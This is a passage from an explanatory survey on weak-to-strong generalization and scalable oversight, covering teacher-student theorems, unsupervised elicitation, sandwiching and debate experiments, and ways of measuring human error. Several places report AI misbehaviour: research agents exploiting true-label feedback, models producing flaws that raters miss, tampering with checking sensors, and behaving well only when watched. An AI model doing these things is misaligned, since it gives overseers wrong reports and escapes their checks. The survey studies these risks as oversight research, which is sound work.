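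A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, but one that represents meaning will find it harder. Suppose a reviewer liked a film about a horrible crime, and the rule labels the review negative because of the word "horrible". If a paraphrase leaves out that word and calls the film incredible, the rule correctly labels it positive. To match both labels, the student would have to give different answers to two reviews that mean the same thing.

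The theorem considers all the labelled inputs that have the same true answer. Let α be the share of these that the teacher mislabels. Each input has neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and a student is robust at an input if it gives all the input's neighbours the same answer as the input. Let U be the set of correctly labelled inputs that some possible student answers correctly and robustly. The labels have (c, q)-expansion if, for every such U that contains more than a share q of the correctly labelled inputs,

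share of mislabelled inputs with a neighbour in U > c × (share of correctly labelled inputs in U).

If c is 0.9, a student that is right and robust on all the correctly labelled inputs must also be right on more than 90% of the mislabelled ones, because its right answers carry over to their neighbours. The theorem turns this into a limit on the student's true error rate:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + N × 2α/(1 − 2α).

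D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and N is the share of inputs at which the student isn't robust. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with it 20% of the time, and the student is robust everywhere. If c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%. If c is 0.3, the limit is 31%, which is higher than the teacher's error rate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

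| Condition | When it fails |
|---|---|
| α is above 0 and below one half for each true answer | Most of the teacher's labels are wrong, as with a popular misconception |
| The labels have (c, q)-expansion with q < ¾(1 − 2α), and c is large enough to be useful | The teacher gets a whole type of question wrong, so the neighbours of a mislabelled question are mislabelled too |
| The student disagrees with the teacher or isn't robust on at most a share (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of inputs | The student reacts to wording instead of meaning, or has learned little from the labels |

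The teacher who mislabels percentages fails the second condition. A paraphrased percentage question is still about percentages, so its label is wrong too, and correct labels on other types of question don't help the student correct it. With the random teacher, most mislabelled questions have correctly labelled neighbours. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan also prove a version that requires the student to answer consistently across most neighbours rather than all of them, which is more realistic for ordinary models.

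They tested the theory on real film reviews, with a student that represented each review's meaning. Among negative reviews, c was about 0.85. The crude rule was wrong 11% of the time, and the student was wrong 4% of the time in the worst of five training runs. Among positive reviews, c was about 0.50. The rule was wrong 33% of the time, and the student was wrong 35% of the time in its worst run. The student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the theory had suggested. The values of c are estimates from a rough search, and calculating them required the true labels.

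### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

The student in the percentages example failed because it could match its teacher perfectly. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general connection between matching the teacher and failing to improve. For tasks where the answer is a number,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

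where each error is an average squared distance from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.07, the student's error is at most 0.03.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Everything the student could learn forms a region, with the truth inside it and the teacher outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

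This argument needs four conditions. Error must be measured as squared error. The set of functions the student can learn must be convex, as it is when developers train only a model's last linear layer. The true function must belong to that set. And training must find the best match to the teacher across all inputs, not just a sample.

If the student can represent the teacher's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. If the student can't represent the truth, it may disagree with the teacher because it isn't capable of the task. A second theorem accounts for this with a term proportional to √ε, where ε is the smallest error the student could achieve with perfect labels. It also adds terms for limited data, and reducing these by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many labels. A developer who sees a large misfit therefore needs some reason to think the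 student could represent the truth before concluding that it has improved on the teacher.

Most of the tasks discussed here involve choosing an answer rather than estimating a number. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for such tasks. The extended result still requires the student's possible models to form a convex set, which most neural networks don't satisfy when developers train the whole network. The paper therefore also considers weighted mixtures of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

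Other theoretical work is less encouraging. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student is limited mainly by the quality of the teacher and the danger of training too long on the teacher's labels. A good teacher must also be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a pretrained model that developers train briefly on a weak teacher's labels. In its framework, both the model's starting knowledge and the labels are biased, and mixing them generally doesn't produce the truth, however much data there is.

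### Structured errors in medical images

The random teacher in the example is easier to learn from than the patterned one, and the same is often true of real teachers. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares students that learned from an AI model's labels for medical images with students that learned from true labels flipped at random as often as the model was wrong. The scores below are differences in AUC. AUC is the probability that a student ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a student that guesses.

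| Images | Share of labels wrong | Effect of the AI model's errors, compared with random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PCAM) | 27.2% | 0.09 to 0.11 lower |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 20.5% | Also much lower |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 28.3% | 0.03 to 0.04 higher |

On the tissue samples, students trained on the AI model's labels scored about 0.85, while those trained on labels with random errors scored about 0.95. The chest X-ray results show that structured errors aren't always harmful. With 15 possible findings, a model's wrong label may still be a near miss that carries some information a random error lacks. The experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

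A teacher's mistakes can do more damage when the student later meets unfamiliar material. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can then ruin the student's learning altogether. It proposes training a separate function on a model's internal activations to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. This could help where the teacher's confidence is misleading, but only if the function can recognize wrong labels without relying on the teacher's own assessment of them.

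### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could avoid wrong labels by asking people to label only questions they can answer reliably. The student would then have no mistakes to copy, but it would have to use what it learned from these questions to answer harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove a related theorem about inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled. It requires these inputs to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. In the film-review test, the student was wrong on at most 16% of unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of unlabelled positive ones, much better than guessing. But a review without the word "horrible" has close paraphrases that include it, while a proof that nobody can check may have no close neighbours among the proofs that people can check.

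Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles with low difficulty ratings on a chess website. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Later results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes research in which training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data, and other research in which the hardest examples produced most of the gains. Part of the disagreement may come from dividing questions crudely into "easy" and "hard". Also, the questions that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models.

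Even perfect labels on easy questions fit two rules equally well, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give," because people answer those questions correctly. The rules differ only on the hard questions, which have no labels, so adding more easy questions can't show which rule the student has learned. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers can't directly measure transfer from easy to hard tasks if they can't judge performance on the hard task.

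### Doing without the teacher

If a strong model already has the right concept, developers might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data by searching for the most coherent set of labels. They score a set by

weight × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions).

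The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the other labels, and resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labeled true. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
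|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |

The first two results are impressive for a method that uses no outside labels. The third is weaker evidence that a model can go beyond human judgment, because the correct answers in that test were majority votes among four people, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, though the scores came from another reward model.

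*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description in a coding scheme that the pretrained model supplies. The method therefore favors simple theories, but the pretrained model determines what counts as simple, as the programming language did for Armstrong and Mindermann. The method works if the concept that developers want is simple for the model, but it did no better than guessing when Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun.

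More worryingly, some other concept may be more salient in the model than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no labels, or labels only on easy tasks. They took mathematical problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with a solution chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution had less effect, and changing its tense had almost none. When the task was to judge whether politicians' and commentators' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

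The methods had other weaknesses. Most recognized malicious computer commands poorly when trained on sets where at least 99% of the commands were safe, as they would be in practice. They were also about as confident about political value judgments as about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or the exact method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues, and some of their datasets were artificial. But their results show how a student can still follow other people's opinions after a fallible teacher is removed.

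### AI agents searching for better training methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, that had to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

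Several of the agents' methods resemble the theory. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the labels that best fitted the student's representation of the examples, partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label. This removes isolated mistakes, but it would keep a mistake that covers a whole type of question, because similar examples would all have the same wrong label. Another method reached 0.78 by estimating how the teacher's reliability varied between examples and relying more on the student's predictions where the teacher seemed unreliable. Both methods depend on the student's initial representation or predictions being good.

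The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. The method that relied on the student's opinion worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's unaided judgments were much worse. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's opinions.

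The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from the true labels, which developers would not have on a task with unknown answers. The agents exploited this feedback by trying many random starting points and keeping the best. On other tasks, they found shortcuts that bypassed the teacher, such as picking the most common answer to a math problem. The best method's success on new tasks suggests that it is more than a product of repeated guessing, but the agents still relied on true labels to find it.

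### Whether people's mistakes are as hard to copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. If this held for human teachers, weak-to-strong generalization would become more reliable as models improved.

A strong student may copy the mistakes of human teachers more readily than those of a small model. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict what people write, including their misconceptions, oversights and bad arguments, but gives it much less practice at predicting the errors of a particular small model. A student with human teachers may therefore learn to predict what a person would say as easily as what is true, and when people make systematic mistakes, predicting what they would say fits their labels better. Burns and colleagues call this difference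 in how easily errors can be imitated "imitation saliency", and warn that it may make their results with small-model teachers too optimistic.

If raters never check figures, a student that can spot an invented figure can predict that they will approve a summary that contains one. Knowing the truth helps this student predict where the raters will go wrong, so it doesn't protect the student from copying them.

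The 2023 experiments also differ from future training because the large models had probably been pretrained on many similar questions with good human answers, which may have made the correct concept unusually easy to bring out. On tasks beyond human ability, no such answers would exist. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with two image models that had learned from pictures without labels. When a much weaker image classifier taught them to name objects, they recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. A student can therefore improve on its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining, but this teacher wasn't human either.

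The evidence from human teachers is thin. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written, a task on which a pretrained model can reach about 80% accuracy. The people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% correct on the 48 training pairs. Given those labels as examples, the model did not show its full ability. Because the labels were so few and barely better than guessing, this result is weak evidence about how a student would treat more competent raters.

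Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model on questions that adults can check. That would test human mistakes directly, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones. Models are trained on far more writing by adults than by children, so they may imitate adults' mistakes more easily.

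## Testing an assumption about error when the right answer is unknown

An experiment in which children supervise a strong model would work because adults know the answers to the questions. But developers most need to know how people go wrong on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a new AI system is safe. Even on those questions, the feedback itself can show that some assumptions about human error are false.

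### What feedback can reveal by itself

Suppose two raters answer the same yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20% of them. One of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. That rules out an error bound of 5%, even though nobody knows any of the right answers. But if the raters agree on everything, they could both be right every time or wrong every time. We can therefore use feedback to prove that an error bound is too low, but never to prove that it is high enough.

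Other assumptions are lopsided in the same way.

| Assumption | Feedback that would contradict it | Failure that only outside answers would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A single score for each output explains raters' choices | Loops of preferences that no scores can fit | A shared liking for something other than value, such as length |
| Errors are random | Raters who disagree with each other but never with themselves | A mistake that everyone makes every time |
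| Raters err independently | Patterns of agreement that independent errors can't produce | A misconception that all the raters share |
| True claims are easier to defend | Verdicts that change with the debaters' wording, although the evidence stays the same | A false claim that wins however the debaters word it |
| A student model corrects its fallible teacher | A student that always agrees with the teacher | Disagreements in which the teacher was right |

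Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the debate assumption with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each person read a debate between two AI systems about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The trick moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether the side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Researchers can measure this shift without knowing who committed the crime. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. None of the four kinds of trick had a significant effect by itself.

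Ruling out the failures in the right-hand column takes answers from somewhere else.

### Borrowing an answer key from experts

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers "sandwich" an AI system between two groups of people, one less capable than the system at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the system without help from the experts, who score the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then grade it.

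Sandwiching measures how far an oversight method closes the gap in performance between non-experts and experts. It relies on the experts being right. For its results to apply to future systems, non-experts overseeing today's AI must also make the same sort of mistakes as experts overseeing a stronger AI.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and they let participants question a chatbot but not retrain it. One set of questions came from exams in many subjects. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had at most five minutes per question, which was too short to read a whole story.

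| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and model together did better than either alone, but the figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each task because that person scored above 80% unaided and so hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers couldn't. And they were overconfident. When the four people's combined vote was 99% confident, the most the scale allowed, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

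Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software requirements, and an expert evaluation measures how well the result matches what the non-experts wanted.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts from the 2022 experiment to find out where the improvement had come from. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If people had been catching the model's mistakes by cross-examining it, one might expect longer conversations to produce better answers, not worse ones.

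Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In a hypothetical example, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 55%, close to what the participants managed alone. If they instead copied a model that was right on 65% of the rest, they would score 79%, beating the model without spotting a flaw in anything it told them.

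But if the model already knows everything the humans know, it makes mistakes only on questions where they defer to it, so the team scores no better than the model alone. This kind of oversight gets worse as models learn more.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't account for the improvement on the story questions. People had no prior knowledge of the stories, and the length of their conversations made no difference to their accuracy.

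### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that participants were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

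| Who answered | Preliminary experiment | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| People without the AI | 55% (first guesses) | 73% (ten people doing online research) |

Neither kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy, and no group using the AI was more accurate than the AI itself. The arguments for both sides seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The 192 participants each faced one such question, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, people had noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled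 at deception.

More worryingly, people in the main experiment became more confident in the AI's answer after 20 minutes of research, even when that answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Many had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took that as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions on the list of things to look up were likely to help a non-expert discover the AI's mistakes. In the first wave of participants, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues say their results apply to these simple methods and reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

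The ten people who worked without the AI are too few for a firm conclusion, but they were as accurate as the others, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others. They might also have been more useful as overseers. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have caught about 73% of its errors, whereas someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75% and caught none of its errors.

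### Planted flaws

Overall accuracy can therefore be a bad measure of oversight when the AI is usually right. Giving people work with known flaws and counting how many they find is more informative. McAleese and colleagues did this by paying programmers to insert bugs. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong. Some of the flaws are AI models' own mistakes, and others came from experts or from models instructed to insert them.

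The notes can be used to test whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real flaw. In one set of programming examples, each argument reaches the right verdict on a program but misidentifies its errors. A judge who rejects work for bad reasons may do well on a test but fail on harder material.

Planted flaws can stand in for natural ones only if they are about equally hard to find. A system trained to win approval will tend to produce whichever flaws its raters miss, and people can't plant a kind of flaw they haven't thought of. The answer key can also be incomplete. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes answers that avoided the planted false claim but contained a different, genuine error. If a judge reported that error, an automatic score would count the report as a false alarm.

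### Separating blindness from leniency

A judge can miss flaws because they look like sound work or because the judge is reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that every piece of work gives the judge some impression of how flawed it is, and that the judge rejects anything above a threshold. The impressions from sound and flawed work form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The judge's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres:

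d′ = z(share of flawed work rejected) − z(share of sound work rejected),

where z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. A judge with the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold would catch about 71% of the errors and wrongly reject about 29% of the correct ratings. These experts were therefore lenient, and if encouraged to be stricter, they would catch more errors but also reject more correct ratings. They also did not always act on the problems they noticed. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's was wrong, barely more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

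In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to five AI overseers that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The overseers caught nearly every planted error, however thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. But as these claims grew more detailed, one overseer's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. An accuracy score would also have fallen, but it would not have shown whether the overseer had become too trusting or too suspicious. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view, so the experiment did not test errors that are hard to see.

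A single d′ can hide the fact that someone misses one kind of flaw entirely. Someone who catches every arithmetic slip but no invented figures can have the same score as someone who catches half of each. To see the difference, researchers have to calculate d′ separately for each kind of flaw, so they must already know what kinds there are.

### Putting a number on ε

Irving's debate protocol requires a conclusion to hold even if a share ε of the human answers is wrong. When Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, Irving first suggested paying for better judgments, for instance from larger teams with more expertise and time.

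Developers could do this for a small random sample. If the better judgments were perfect, the arithmetic would be the same as for random checks on a prover, so 300 questions without an error would be good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Ten such questions would show only that the rate is probably below 26%.

Careful judgments can also be wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked AI judges' verdicts on a few dozen cases, and one disagreement arose because the person had misread the instructions. In general,

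error rate of ordinary judgments ≤ rate of disagreement with careful ones + error rate of careful ones.

If ordinary and careful judgments disagree on 2% of questions, and the careful ones are wrong on at most 1%, then the ordinary ones are wrong on at most 3%. But the 1% limit is an assumption that the comparison can't establish. If expert teams share a misconception with everyone else, comparing their judgments won't reveal it, however large the sample.

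*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can rule out an answer in their own field without knowing which one is right. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. Someone who answers wrongly 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out option about 10% of the time, so multiplying that figure by three gives their error rate. This works only if the specialists are right about what they rule out and don't favour the most obviously wrong option.

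The sample must also come from the questions that trained debaters ask, so developers would have to sample again whenever further training changed those questions.

Irving's fallback was to raise ε until debate stops making progress on a task, then lower it a little. Suppose progress stops at 2% and developers settle on 1.5%. The 2% mainly reflects how many wrong answers an honest argument can survive. Progress could stop there whether people's actual error rate is 0.5%, which the protocol would tolerate, or 5%, which it wouldn't. People also have to judge what counts as progress, and they might count false conclusions they had accepted.

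Developers can use the procedure to find the largest safety margin that a task allows. If a careful sample then shows that people get 4% of the relevant questions wrong, developers know that no useful setting of ε is safe for that task.

### From questions with answers to questions without

All these designs test people on questions that somebody can answer, at least in part. Cotra argues that the results could still carry over to questions nobody can answer. If the same method works in several fields, and for non-experts at several levels of ability, there is little reason to expect it to fail once an AI becomes slightly better than the best people. This argument is reasonable, but it is much weaker for an AI that is far better than the best people. A commenter on Cotra's post was less hopeful even about sandwiching, arguing that business owners have depended for centuries on lawyers whose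 contracts they can't evaluate, and still have no good solution.

The step is more credible if researchers can predict results before they see the answer key. They could measure how often judges miss flaws at three levels of difficulty, forecast the miss rate at a fourth, and then check the forecast against the key. A miss rate that stays flat as both the questions and the AI get harder to handle is better evidence than a low rate at one level. Recchia and colleagues recommend varying both the questions and the AI, and comparing every method with simply deferring to the AI.

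It also helps to know why a method works. If it works because people know things the AI doesn't, there is reason to expect it to fail once the AI learns them. A method that relies on a second camera to show whether the robot is holding the object should keep working as long as the camera does. Cotra warns that even this kind of evidence may become unreliable, since a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to check results.

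The hardest case is an AI system that behaves well only when people can check its work. Its record on questions with known answers wouldn't show how it behaves on questions people can't check. Developers can mix the two kinds of question together, but a capable system may be able to tell which ones people can check.
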